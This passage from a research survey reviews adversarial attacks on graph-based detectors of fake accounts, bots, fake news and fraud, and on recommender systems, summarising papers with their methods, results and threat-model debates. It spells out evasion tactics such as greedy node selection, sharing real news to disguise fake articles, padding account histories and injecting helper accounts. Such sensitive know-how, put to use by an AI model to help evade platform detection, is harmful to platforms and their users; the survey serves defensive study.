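An attacker has to get past all four layers and, if blocked, usually can't tell which one was responsible. If the access layer's evidence against an account is inconclusive, Facebook may let the account continue with a lower limit on its activity. It may also ban the user, remove the content, ask for a CAPTCHA or wait, and the same action by an attacker can lead to different responses at different times.

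This makes it expensive to learn from which accounts survive. Suppose that half of one kind of fake account survives and 60% of another kind does. By the usual statistical standards, an attacker would need about 400 accounts of each kind to detect the difference reliably. At the illustrative cost of $1.29 per account, this one comparison would cost about $1,000, and the platform may change its rules in the meantime.

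### Published code and restricted data

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, and the company, now called X, has since released newer versions. The 2023 release left out the training data and the trained weights. That code shows which actions count and how the system narrows its candidates, but it doesn't let an outsider calculate a particular account's score. It can still help attackers. Soon after the release, an entry in a public vulnerability database described how coordinated blocks and reports could lower an account's reputation score.

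In the same year, Twitter ended free access to its data interface, which made the follow network more expensive to copy. Attacks that need the whole graph therefore became less practical, while attacks that exploit a known ranking rule became more practical because Twitter's design had become easier to study.

### An attack without the model's answers

*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) studies an attacker who sees neither the model's weights nor its outputs. This attacker can change the data of at most r existing nodes. None of them can have more than m links, because a real attacker is unlikely to control a celebrity's account. In the experiments, r was 1% of the nodes, and m excluded roughly the best-connected 10% or 30%.

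The attacker does see the whole graph and uses it to decide which nodes to change. Imagine a random walker who, at each step, stays put or moves to one of the neighbours, all with equal probability. M is the matrix of these probabilities, and [M^L]_ji is the probability that a walker who starts at node j is at node i after L steps. The score of node i is

I_i = sum over all nodes j of [M^L]_ji.

If one walker starts at each node, I_i is the expected number of walkers at node i after L steps. The average score is always 1. In a graph where a central node has three neighbours with no other links, the centre's score after one step is 1/4 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.75, and each outer node's is 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75.

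A GNN that averages over neighbours spreads data along the same paths as these walks. Ma and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if node i's data changes slightly, the expected change in the model's total loss is proportional to I_i. The loss measures how far the model's scores are from the right answers. The model's weights affect only the constant of proportionality, which is the same for every node, so the attacker can rank the nodes without knowing the weights.

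In tests, changing the nodes with the highest scores raised the loss a lot but the number of errors much less. Pushing an already misclassified node further in the wrong direction keeps raising the loss, but that node still counts as one error. High-scoring nodes also often influence the same targets. Suppose node A can mislead targets 1 to 10, node B targets 1 to 9, and node C targets 11 to 16. A and B have the two highest scores but together cause only 10 errors, whereas A and C cause 16.

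Ma and colleagues correct for this with a greedy procedure, which makes the best available choice at each step:

1. For each target, mark the 30 nodes where its walks are most likely to end.
2. Choose the permitted node with the most marks.
3. Assume that this node misleads every target that marked it, and delete all of those targets' marks.
4. Rule out the chosen node's direct neighbours, which probably influence similar targets, and repeat from step 2 until r nodes are chosen.

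The table shows the percentage of papers that each model classified correctly when roughly the best-connected 10% of nodes were off limits to the attacker. The deeper model, a jumping knowledge network, has seven layers and combines their outputs.

| Nodes changed | Cora, two-layer model | Cora, deeper model | Citeseer, two-layer model | Citeseer, deeper model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 72.9 |
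| Random | 81.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| Most links | 78.2 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| Highest random-walk score | 79.5 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 60.8 |
| Greedy choice | 78.5 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 46.6 |

The greedy choice did the most damage in three of the four columns. On the deeper Cora model, changing about 27 papers cut accuracy by 33.5 points. Choosing nodes by the random-walk score without the correction did less damage there than choosing them at random. The attacker didn't need to know the number of layers, since Ma and colleagues used four-step walks against models with two and seven layers. When they barred the attacker from roughly the best-connected 30% of nodes, accuracy on the deeper Cora model fell only to 59.1%, so limiting which nodes the attacker could control did reduce the damage.

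However, the attack did use the model's gradients. Ma and colleagues averaged them over all nodes to decide which 2% of data entries to change and in which direction, then made the same change to the data of every chosen node. They argue that a real attacker could get such coarse information from knowledge of the subject. That is plausible for spam, where many people know which words look suspicious, but the experiments don't test it. This assumption matters because making the same change to random nodes lowered the deeper Cora model's accuracy by 17.4 points, about half of the total damage.

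### Part of the graph, or only a few answers

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack with only part of the Cora-ML citation network visible. They revealed the target's neighbours first, then the neighbours' neighbours and so on, and trained the surrogate model on the visible part alone. A direct attack on the target still did significant damage with 10% of the graph visible, or about 280 papers. An attack through other nodes needed more changes and 75% of the graph to be visible, or about 2,100 papers.

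On a follow network, an outsider can often collect the accounts around a target by reading public lists. Those accounts might be enough for a direct attack, even if they are a tiny share of a large network. But the experiment doesn't show whether Nettack needed 10% of the graph or just the target's surroundings. The surrogate also learned from the known topics of some papers, and platforms normally keep the equivalent labels secret.

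Attackers who know little about the graph may try to learn from the model's outputs instead. The G2A2C attack does this, but it needs the model's confidence as well as its verdict. The toy detector from the first section shows how much the confidence helps. Suppose a target has d = 100 and a hidden friend list. An attacker links one account with the value −1 to it and sees the score fall from 1 to 99/101. The attacker can then calculate d and work out that flipping the verdict will take 101 accounts. If the attacker sees only the verdict, the first 100 accounts produce no fraud verdict and give no sign of how close the attack is to succeeding.

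An attacker who sees only verdicts can start with a change large enough to work and then reduce it. If 200 accounts flip the verdict, repeatedly halving the range finds the smallest sufficient number in about eight tries. Each try takes little effort in an experiment, but on a live friendship network it could mean adding or removing dozens of friendships, and the initial 200 accounts might already have exposed the attack.

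The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability, and the organisers ranked teams by successes and then by number of queries. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team of two finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant, who worked alone, finished on day 12. The fourth team probably automated its queries, which would have saved labour, but Facebook's automation layer is designed to stop this.

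### The case for assuming a fully informed attacker

Secrecy makes attacks harder, but many researchers think a defence shouldn't depend on it, mainly because defences have often failed against attacks designed specifically for them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around seven of nine image-recognition defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference that year. They concluded that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

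Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues found the same problem in research on graphs (*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, 2023). They surveyed 49 defences, almost none of which had faced an adaptive attack. Most tests used attacks designed against an undefended model and then transferred to the defended one. The researchers chose seven defences before running any experiments and attacked each with full knowledge of the model, its weights, the data and the defence.

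"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" measured robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changed links, so the result didn't depend on a single budget. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence, reduced this area by 40% on average compared with transferred ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network. One of them, SVD-GCN, simplifies the adjacency matrix to filter out unusual links. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the links.

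A first working attack on a defence that removes links between dissimilar nodes took about half an hour to produce, and one on SVD-GCN took three days. A skilled attacker who learned how such a defence worked could therefore break it quickly. Mujkanovic and colleagues concede that real attackers are unlikely to know everything, but argue that a model that survives a fully informed attack probably has fewer weaknesses for anyone else to find. A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a better attack may exist, so they want anyone who proposes a defence to try seriously to break it.

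### The case for realistic attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most work on defending image classifiers addressed "toy games" not tied to a specific security problem. The usual rules gave the attacker a random image and allowed only tiny changes to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would have to change a given image undetectably, and found no compelling case; a spammer, for instance, can make a new image from scratch.

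In their best-known example, an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash could knock over a stop sign rather than alter it so that a road-sign classifier misreads it, as researchers had done. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. Similarly, someone who wants a platform to demote a rival may find it easier to report the rival from many accounts than to alter the graph around the rival.

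The objection is partly that the rules restrict attackers too much. Graph research has the same problem when it measures an attack by the number of changed links, because an attacker with thousands of cheap accounts has no reason to minimise that number. Its rules can also be too generous, because they let attackers rewrite links between strangers.

Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers use a method that doesn't depend on the current model, the defender can collect examples and train a new model to recognise them. If attackers can study each new model and respond, the defender has no fixed pattern to learn. A platform that retrains often may therefore do well against mass-produced accounts even if its detector would fail against a fully informed attacker, though it can learn only from the fakes it finds.

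Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages from July 2022 that had left a commercial detector uncertain. They reviewed 4,600 pages to find 100 that might have been designed to confuse it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as blurring a logo (23 pages) or cropping it (20), and nothing suggested that they had used gradients. The sample leaves out pages that the detector confidently judged harmless, so it would miss a very successful attack. When they presented the work in 2023, they acknowledged that they couldn't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

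They mainly recommend including costs in threat models. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found only three that gave a cost in money, none of which counted human labour. They see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. They also warn against inventing an extremely weak attacker who needs a sophisticated method when a simpler one would achieve the same goal.

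Later work has supported both sides. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for systems that detect network intrusions, which outsiders can't normally query. But in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how an attack on one learned component could weaken or bypass Gmail's whole malware detection system. Having many components therefore doesn't guarantee that a production system is safe.

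### Knowledge can leak, but a platform can enforce limits

Much of the dispute comes from treating an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as a single assumption. A company can't take back a leaked design, and may not know that it has leaked. But it can limit what an attacker does, because its servers check every action and can refuse to add a follow unless the request comes from the follower's account. These limits can also fail, for example when someone steals a password or bribes an employee, but the company can monitor and repair them.

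A defence can still be useful after its design leaks, even if it is weaker. In the earlier pruning example, the defender cuts links between nodes whose similarity is below zero, and an attacker needs five fake neighbours with the data (0.1, 1). Suppose the defender secretly raises the threshold to 0.5. While the new threshold stays secret, it stops the attack, because all five fake neighbours have a similarity to the target of only about 0.1 and are removed. If it leaks, the attacker can switch to the data (0.58, 1), which just passes. Each fake neighbour then lowers the total by only 0.42, so the attacker needs ten of them instead of five.

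This suggests testing defences against an attacker who knows everything but can take only the actions that the platform allows. In the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, the attacker knows everything but may also add or remove any link within the budget. Removing links was disproportionately effective against GNNGuard and two other defences. Someone who only registers accounts can't remove links between genuine users, so these results probably overstate what that person could do. The defences might still fail, though, because an attacker who knows about pruning can design new nodes to get past it, as attacks using the harmonious adversarial objective did.

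### How test design changes the ranking

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compares seven attacks under the same conditions in more than 453,000 experiments. The attacker knows the training data and labels but not the type of model, and changes between one and five links per target. One of the seven, L1D-RND, is a simple baseline that chooses links using the nodes' degrees and data, without gradients or a surrogate model.

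The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after one changed link, with no retraining. Neighbours tend to be alike in the Pubmed citation network, but often differ in Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles.

| Attack | Pubmed, no defence | Pubmed, GNNGuard | Chameleon, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOttack | 35.9 | 3.1 | 23.5 |
| FGA | 35.6 | 3.6 | 62.4 |
| SGA | 34.3 | 3.5 | 45.5 |
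| PGD | 34.1 | 2.5 | 44.0 |
| Nettack | 33.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| PR-BCD | 29.6 | 4.3 | 58.0 |
| L1D-RND | 10.9 | 6.5 | 21.9 |

The simple baseline is the least damaging attack on Pubmed when the model is undefended and the most damaging when GNNGuard defends it, although the differences between attacks under GNNGuard are small compared with the variation between runs. Against defended models on the three citation networks, the baseline was the most damaging attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Nettack does well on Pubmed but has almost no effect on Chameleon.

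The choice of targets also matters. Many earlier studies followed Nettack in choosing targets mainly by how confidently the model classified them. Ngo and colleagues also targeted the nodes with the most and the fewest links. In undefended models, the attacks they tested caused errors on only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets. In Nettack's original tests, Zügner and colleagues found that 95% of targets with at least 100 links were misclassified. Much of the gap probably comes from the number of changes allowed, since Nettack could make 102 changes for a target with 100 links, while Ngo and colleagues' benchmark allowed at most five.

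Tuning the attacked model also affects the result. Companies normally test several settings before choosing one, but many studies attack a model with fixed settings. In one comparison, tuning changed an attack's error rate by about 15% on average. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes harder on Pubmed.

A perfect score can also be misleading. On Chameleon, GNNGuard had an error rate of zero under every evasion attack because it had removed every link in the graph. Removing the links protects the model from attacks that alter them, but also prevents it from using them to make better predictions.

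Most of the methods were too slow for larger graphs. On a network of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven attacks and two of the undefended models finished within the 120-hour limit. VK's friendship graph has more than a thousand times as many nodes. Bahi adds that the types of model that top public leaderboards are seldom deployed, so a ranking based on them may not hold for the systems companies use.

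The benchmark mostly leaves out adaptive attacks, on the grounds that in practice neither side knows the other's method. Under that assumption, GNNGuard was the best defence on the citation networks. In the adaptive tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, only GRAND and a defence based on a soft median, not GNNGuard, kept some of their advantage over an undefended model.

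## Attacks on detectors of fake news, fraud and bots

People try to evade detectors of fake news, fraud and bots, whereas they have no need to evade a model that sorts research papers by topic. Several studies of these detectors limit the attacker to accounts or other nodes that a single party could plausibly control.

### Sharing real news to disguise fake news

*Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) attacks detectors that classify a news article partly by who shares it. The detectors use a graph whose nodes are users and articles, with a link from each user to every article they shared. An article's data encode its text, and a user's data encode their past posts. A GNN passes these data both ways along the links, so an article looks suspicious if the people who share it also share false stories.

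The attacker controls a fixed set of accounts and can only make them share more articles. The attacker can't delete a share, because the platform may keep a record of it, and can't edit articles. The detector has finished training before the attack. The attacker knows the type of GNN but not its weights, and sees the whole graph, including the labels.

In a direct attack, a controlled account shares the fake article. In an indirect attack, an account that has already shared the fake article then shares articles from trustworthy sources, which makes both the account and the fake article look more credible. The main tests used indirect attacks, which Wang and colleagues consider harder to notice.

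They divided the attacker's accounts into three classes, using real Twitter accounts from two datasets, Politifact and Gossipcop, to represent each class:

| Class | Accounts that represent it | Cost and influence | Accounts, Politifact | Accounts, Gossipcop | New shares per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | Had shared one article | Low | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Part-automated accounts | Had shared more than 10 | Moderate | 50 | 500 | 3 |
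| Paid workers | Had shared more than 20, all real news | High | 20 | 100 | 5 |

The costs are only rankings, not prices. In total, the attacker has 170 accounts and 350 new shares on Politifact.

A separate learning program controls each class, using Q-learning as NIPA does. All three programs share one reward, which depends on whether a surrogate model misclassifies the target. A central controller combines their choices in fixed proportions.

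The next table shows the share of fake Politifact articles that each detector misclassified after the attack. GAT is a graph attention network, GCN is a graph convolutional network, and GraphSAGE is a GNN that can work from a sample of each node's neighbours.

| Attack | GAT | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 new accounts, random links | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 170 existing accounts, random links | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
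| Bots only, planned | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Part-automated accounts only, planned | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Paid workers only, planned | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| All three classes, planned | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

The coordinated attack did much better than the new accounts, but it used 170 accounts instead of 15 and planned its links instead of choosing them at random. All 170 accounts, including the bots, existed before the attack. The new accounts had an unrealistic advantage too, since each received the average data of 20 existing accounts, which gave it a record of posts it had never written. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an attacker could do by registering new accounts and planning their links.

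Planning seems to have mattered more than using existing accounts. With random links, the 170 existing accounts did about as well as the 15 new ones, and planning at least doubled the existing accounts' success rate. On Gossipcop, the coordinated attack had success rates of 0.21, 0.64 and 0.36 against the three detectors, compared with 0.12, 0.32 and 0.22 for new accounts.

Some of the lower figures may reflect ordinary mistakes. Without any attack, GAT misclassified 14% of Politifact articles and GraphSAGE 20%, so rates of 0.12 and 0.14 are no evidence that the new accounts had any effect. GCN was clearly vulnerable, because its error rate was much lower without an attack, at 13%.

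Widely shared articles were much harder to disguise. In a separate test on Politifact with ten paid workers, the attack's success rates on articles with fewer than ten shares were 0.16 for GAT, 0.30 for GCN and 0.21 for GraphSAGE. On articles with 100 or more shares, they were 0.03, 0.06 and 0.03. But every article starts with no shares, so an attacker can act soon after publication, when the detector has little evidence. The article may have spread widely by the time the detector becomes hard to fool.

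### What an account's history is worth

A small example shows why an account's sharing record can matter. Let each real article have the value +1 and each fake one −1, and let an account's value be the mean over all the articles it has shared. The detector classifies an article as real if its sharers' values add up to more than zero. Suppose a fake article has four sharers who have shared only fake articles, so their values add up to −4.

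An attacker's account that shares this article and h real ones has the value (h − 1)/(h + 1). The number of such accounts needed to change the verdict depends on h:

| Real articles shared | Account's value | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 3 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 5 |

A fake article looks more suspicious when an account with no sharing history shares it. But this history is easy to build, because sharing an article requires nobody's consent and a new account can share 20 real articles on its first day. A detector that uses only data on who shared what can't distinguish that account from one that shared the same articles over five years. The history is much harder to fake if the detector also uses the dates when the account joined and shared each article.

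In an indirect attack, a long record can even be a disadvantage. If an account has shared only the fake article, sharing one real article raises its value from −1 to 0. If it has also shared 20 real articles, sharing one more raises its value only from 0.905 to 0.909.

This may help explain why the paid workers weren't clearly better than the bots in the main results. On Politifact, 20 workers and 100 bots each had 100 new shares in total. The workers did slightly better against GCN and worse against the other two detectors. On Gossipcop, 100 workers with 500 shares roughly matched 1,000 bots with 1,000 shares. These results suggest that one worker was worth roughly five to ten bots, partly because each worker could make five new shares. An attacker would then have little reason to pay more than ten times as much for a worker as for a bot, unless bots were more likely to be removed.

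Wang and colleagues also varied the number of accounts, and in those tests the workers did best for a given budget. But the workers' results are hard to interpret, because the indirect attack requires accounts that have already shared the target. The workers had by definition shared only real news, so none of them could have shared a fake target.

When accounts that had mostly shared real news attacked directly, by sharing the fake articles themselves, the success rate rose against GAT but fell against GCN and GraphSAGE. An attacker who doesn't know which type of model the platform uses therefore can't be sure whether to attack directly.

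### Fraud groups that hide behind new nodes

Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, studied only injection attacks. In their scenario, a group of fraudsters already has nodes in the graph and adds new ones around them to make the old ones look honest. The detector is already trained. The attacker sees the graph and some labels, and plans the attack on a surrogate model.

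Their method, MonTi, designs all the new nodes together:

1. It selects up to 128 existing nodes within two links of the group as possible neighbours.
2. It feeds the group's nodes, these candidates and blank new nodes into a transformer, a neural network that lets the representation of each node depend on all the others.
3. It produces the new nodes' data and a score for every possible link at the same time.
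4. It links each new node to at least one member of the group, then adds the highest-scoring links until the budget runs out.

Unlike most earlier injection attacks, MonTi can give one new node many links and another only one.

The main tests used three graphs, and none of them has accounts as nodes:

| Graph | Node | What forms a group | Average group in the test | Average new nodes | Average new links |
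|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | News article | Fake articles tweeted by the same user | 11.6 | 52 | 2,356 |
| YelpChi | Review | Fake reviews by one user, or of one product in the same month | 4.9 | 25 | 2,120 |
| LifeIns | Medical insurance claim | Fraudulent claims grouped with advice from the insurer's experts | 5.5 | 19 | 130 |

MonTi therefore adds about three to five new nodes for every node it tries to hide. The next table shows what percentage of the groups' nodes three specialised fraud detectors misclassified before and after the attack. The attack used an ordinary graph convolutional network as its surrogate.

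| Detector | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0 → 88.4 | 29.8 → 55.6 | 16.4 → 18.6 |
| PC-GNN | 55.6 → 89.4 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 16.2 → 19.8 |
| GAGA | 21.7 → 41.3 | 28.0 → 29.6 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select a node's neighbours by their similarity to it, while GAGA groups neighbours by their known labels. The nodes that MonTi adds have no label, so GAGA puts them in the unlabelled group, which limits their influence. A platform can similarly give new accounts less weight until it has checked them.

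The attack had little effect on two of the detectors in the insurance graph. Choi and colleagues point out that claims have discrete data, which leaves the attacker fewer options. But the choice of detector can matter as much as the data. On the same graph, the attack raised the share of fraudulent claims that an ordinary graph convolutional network misclassified from 27.7% to 99.5% when the surrogate was the same type of network.

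In tests with one new node and one link against a single target, MonTi also raised misclassification from 20.3% to 96.4% on a graph of Amazon products and from 24.3% to 85.3% on the Pubmed citation network.

Larger groups seemed to be more dangerous. Choi and colleagues measured size by counting a group's nodes and their direct neighbours. On GossipCop-S, CARE-GNN's error rate rose from 48.0% to 58.7% for groups of size 10 or less, and from 55.0% to 98.7% for those above 1,000. But the budget also grew with size, from one added article for the smallest groups to at least 50 for the largest, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

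The detectors CARE-GNN and PC-GNN misclassified about 78% of the targets in GossipCop-S even when the attacker's new articles copied the data of random existing articles. GAGA misclassified only 25.7%, little more than without an attack. The attack left the error rate on other nodes almost unchanged, so a platform that tracked only overall accuracy wouldn't notice it.

MonTi's links are less realistic. In GossipCop-S, two articles become neighbours when several users tweet both. MonTi gives each new article about 45 links on average, and for each link an attacker would need several accounts to tweet both articles. In YelpChi, fixed rules determine the links. For example, a five-star review links to every other five-star review of the same product. One fake review can therefore gain dozens of links at once, but MonTi chooses each link individually, which a reviewer can't do.

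In the insurance graph, every new node is another claim that the insurer will examine. A group would have to file about 19 new claims to protect five or six original ones, and each new claim would need a policyholder and a diagnosis. Choi and colleagues mention that fraudsters may work with doctors or insurance agents, who could supply some of these. The experiments measure whether the original claims escape detection but not whether the insurer would flag the new ones, and a group that lost all 19 would have gained little.

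### Bots that shield other bots

*My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on social-bot detectors in which the attacker already runs a bot and adds one new account to help it evade detection. The new account has one follow link, either to the bot or to one of its neighbours. To succeed fully, the attack must get the detector to classify both accounts as human. This is among the more realistic threat models in the field, because the attacker already controls the bot and needs nobody's consent for the follow link. The attacker doesn't know the detector's design, but can copy the public network and train a surrogate detector on it.

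The researchers adapted G-NIA, the single-node attack described earlier, to choose the new account's data and link, and tested it on four types of GNN. In Cresci-15, a Twitter dataset of 5,301 accounts, the detectors classified about 95% of the target bots as human after the attack and caught almost none of the new accounts. In samples of about 50,000 accounts from the newer TwiBot-22 dataset, they classified between 74% and 94% of the targets as human and caught between 3% and 13% of the new accounts.

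These success rates probably overstate what the new account achieved, because the paper doesn't report how many of the bots had already escaped detection before the attack. When the researchers gave the new account a copy of the target bot's data, the attack still succeeded 74% to 86% of the time on TwiBot-22. Linking the new account to a random node near the target also made little difference. The careful design mainly helped the new account itself avoid detection, since the detectors caught 27% to 39% of the copies but a far smaller share of the designed accounts.

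Even that protection depended on a good surrogate model. The main surrogate distinguished between types of link. When the attack used a simpler one that didn't, the detectors caught 67% to 80% of the new accounts on TwiBot-22.

*RoBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker a larger set of 200 accounts: 100 automated bots, 50 part-automated accounts and 50 "evolving" bots that imitate genuine users. As in the fake-news attack, a separate learning program controls each class. The programs can only add links between the attacker's accounts and the targets. They train against a graph convolutional network, and the attack transfers to six types of detector.

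The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of these detectors before and after the attack. MGTAB is a densely connected Twitter dataset, and MGTAB-Large adds 400,000 unlabelled accounts to it.

| Dataset | Larger class among labelled accounts | Links added | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 63% bots | About 2,100 | 91.8 → 63.2 | 92.0 → 48.2 | 95.1 → 56.6 |
| TwiBot-20 | 56% bots | About 9,100 | 79.1 → 71.9 | 85.5 → 54.1 | 85.4 → 84.0 |
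| MGTAB-Large | 73% humans | About 9,300 | 83.3 → 70.8 | 83.4 → 72.2 | 86.5 → 84.6 |
| MGTAB | 73% humans | About 6,000 | 78.5 → 76.1 | 73.0 → 72.2 | 85.7 → 83.4 |

GraphSAGE held up well on the two large graphs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its sampling of neighbours, which leaves out many of the fake links. They attribute the small losses on MGTAB to its density, since 6,000 new links are few among 1.7 million. But GAT had little accuracy to lose there, because it scored about 73% before the attack, the same as a detector that called every account human. In a later experiment in the paper, GAT started from 84.4% on MGTAB, and an improved version of the attack lowered the six detectors' accuracy by an average of 15.5 percentage points. A dense graph may therefore offer less protection than the main results suggest.

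Accuracy is also a poor measure of success for someone who wants to hide bots. Any misclassified target counts as a success for the attack, including a genuine user labelled as a bot. On Cresci-15, GCN's accuracy after the attack matched the share of bots in the data, which is the accuracy a detector would get by labelling every account a bot. That would not hide any bots, though it would harm genuine users and might suit someone who wants a rival banned.

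Cheap accounts caused much of the loss in accuracy. On TwiBot-20, the 100 automated bots alone reduced GAT's accuracy from 85.5% to 59.5%. Adding the part-automated accounts lowered it to 54.4%, and adding the imitations of genuine users lowered it to 54.1%. The imitations had a larger effect on Cresci-15, where they lowered GCN's accuracy from 73.1% to 63.2%.

### Turning numbers back into a profile

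An attack on a GNN often produces a list of numbers, but an attacker needs an account that a platform would turn into those numbers. *My Brother Helps Me* is unusual because it tries to produce such an account. The researchers trained two small neural networks to convert the surrogate's internal representation back into profile data. One recovers counts, such as followers and active days, and the other yes-or-no properties, such as whether the account uses the default picture. They couldn't recover text, so the new account has no description and no posts.

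They then restricted the counts to values they considered within an attacker's reach:

| Profile data | Limit for the new account | Average in TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 0 | 41,230 |
| Active days | 100 | 2,128 |
| Length of screen name | 15 characters | 14 characters |
| Accounts followed | 5,000 | 2,251 |
| Statuses (Twitter's term for posts) | 40,000 | 21,689 |

The first two limits suit a new account, but each limit applies to one value separately, so the values can be impossible in combination. An account that follows 5,000 others has 5,000 out-links, but the attack gives the new account only one link in the graph. An account with 40,000 posts in 100 days would have posted 400 times a day, yet its text is blank. A detector that compared these values with one another could recognise such an account without a GNN.

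RoBCtrl creates its imitations with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. It adds some noise to a genuine account's data and then removes it, which produces a slightly altered copy. This copy is a list of numbers, which RoBCtrl doesn't turn into a name, a picture or posts. An impersonator could copy those from the genuine profile without a diffusion model, although an exact copy might be easier to spot.

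Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe another attack, ARI-FGSM, that changes the profile data of existing accounts but not their links. It repeatedly picks one number at random, such as the count of followers, friends, posts or active days, and moves it in the direction that increases the detector's error. Each number must stay between the lowest and highest values in the dataset. A value that is common in the data can still be out of reach for a particular account, as a long record of active days is for a new one, although the survey calls the changes realistic. Retraining the detector on successful attacks made it more robust without reducing its accuracy.

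### Signals outside the graph

None of these experiments gives the detector information about devices, internet addresses or payments. Researchers rarely have it, because platforms keep such data private.

The labels in public datasets are also imperfect. The fake accounts in Cresci-15 came from three online markets, so they represent what sellers offered at the time. For TwiBot-20, five people judged each account, and the researchers generally accepted a label if at least four agreed. A bot that fooled the annotators would be labelled human, so detectors trained on this dataset learn mostly from bots that people can recognise.

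The basic weakness of averaging over neighbours probably carries over to live platforms, but the success rates are less likely to, because other evidence can outweigh the graph.

Suppose again that 5% of accounts are fake, and that a platform multiplies the odds that an account is fake by a factor for each signal, as SybilEdge does for each friend request. In this invented example, an account's factor is 20 for the graph and 10 for its device, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 200:19, a probability of 91%. If an attack on the graph lowers the factor of 20 to one half, the probability falls to 21%. But if the attacker runs the extra accounts from the same device, the device may look more suspicious. If its factor rises from 10 to 50, the probability rises to 57%.

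An attacker can evade device checks by using a separate device and internet address for each account, but this makes every account more expensive. Paid workers already have their own phones, addresses and payment details, so device checks would hinder bots most. The fake-news experiment leaves these checks out, so it probably overstates how useful bots are compared with workers.

Payments create a similar problem for fraudsters, because an insurance claim names someone who will receive the money. If the new claims name the same people as the old ones, the insurer has another way to connect the group. If they name other people, the group has to recruit them and trust them with the money.

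The three kinds of attacker face different time constraints. Someone promoting a fake article may have only hours before it stops spreading, so the accounts they control have to act close together, which is a sign of coordination. A group of insurance fraudsters has to stay hidden only until the insurer pays, unless the insurer audits old claims. A bot operator can add helper accounts slowly over months, but the bots must then keep passing every new check the platform introduces.

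## Attacks on recommender systems through fake profiles

An attacker who can only register accounts has more freedom in a recommender system than on a social network, because nobody has to accept a new account's links to items. Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which infers what one user will like from the behaviour of users with similar histories. A fake profile (an attacker's account together with its invented ratings, clicks or purchases) can therefore affect real users without any attack edges, as long as it has some items in common with them.

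Most research on these attacks is done offline. Researchers add fake profiles to a public dataset and train a recommender on the result. They usually measure the attack's success by the hit ratio, the share of real users whose top 10 or 20 recommendations include the attacker's item.

### Ratings that imitate the average user

*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Lam and Riedl added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts to promote or demote 22 films. Each fake account rated every film, giving the target films the highest or lowest rating and the others random ratings around either the overall mean of 3.6 out of 5 or each film's own average, which the site published.

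They attacked two common algorithms. The user-based algorithm predicts user u's rating of film i as

p(u, i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u, v) [r(v, i) − r̄(v)] / Σ w(u, v),

where r̄ is a user's average rating and w measures how similar two users' ratings are. Both sums run over the 20 most similar users v who have rated the film. The item-based algorithm instead averages the ratings that user u gave to the films most similar to i.

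The table shows how many of the 22 target films appeared in a user's top 40 on average.

| Attack | User-based | Item-based |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Promotion, 25 accounts, film averages | 7.9 | 0.62 |
| Promotion, 100 accounts, film averages | 11.5 | 0.52 |
| Promotion, 100 accounts, random ratings | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| Demotion, 100 accounts, film averages | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Demotion, 100 accounts, random ratings | 0.39 | 1.04 |

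The user-based algorithm is vulnerable because fake accounts can be among the 20 neighbours. An account with an average rating of 3.6 that gives the target a 5 contributes +1.4. If all 20 neighbours are such accounts, the predicted rating is 1.4 above the user's average, and adding more has no further effect. This probably explains why 25 accounts raised predicted ratings by 1.03 points and 100 accounts by only 1.30. Fake accounts can influence which films the item-based algorithm counts as similar, but not how real users rated those films.

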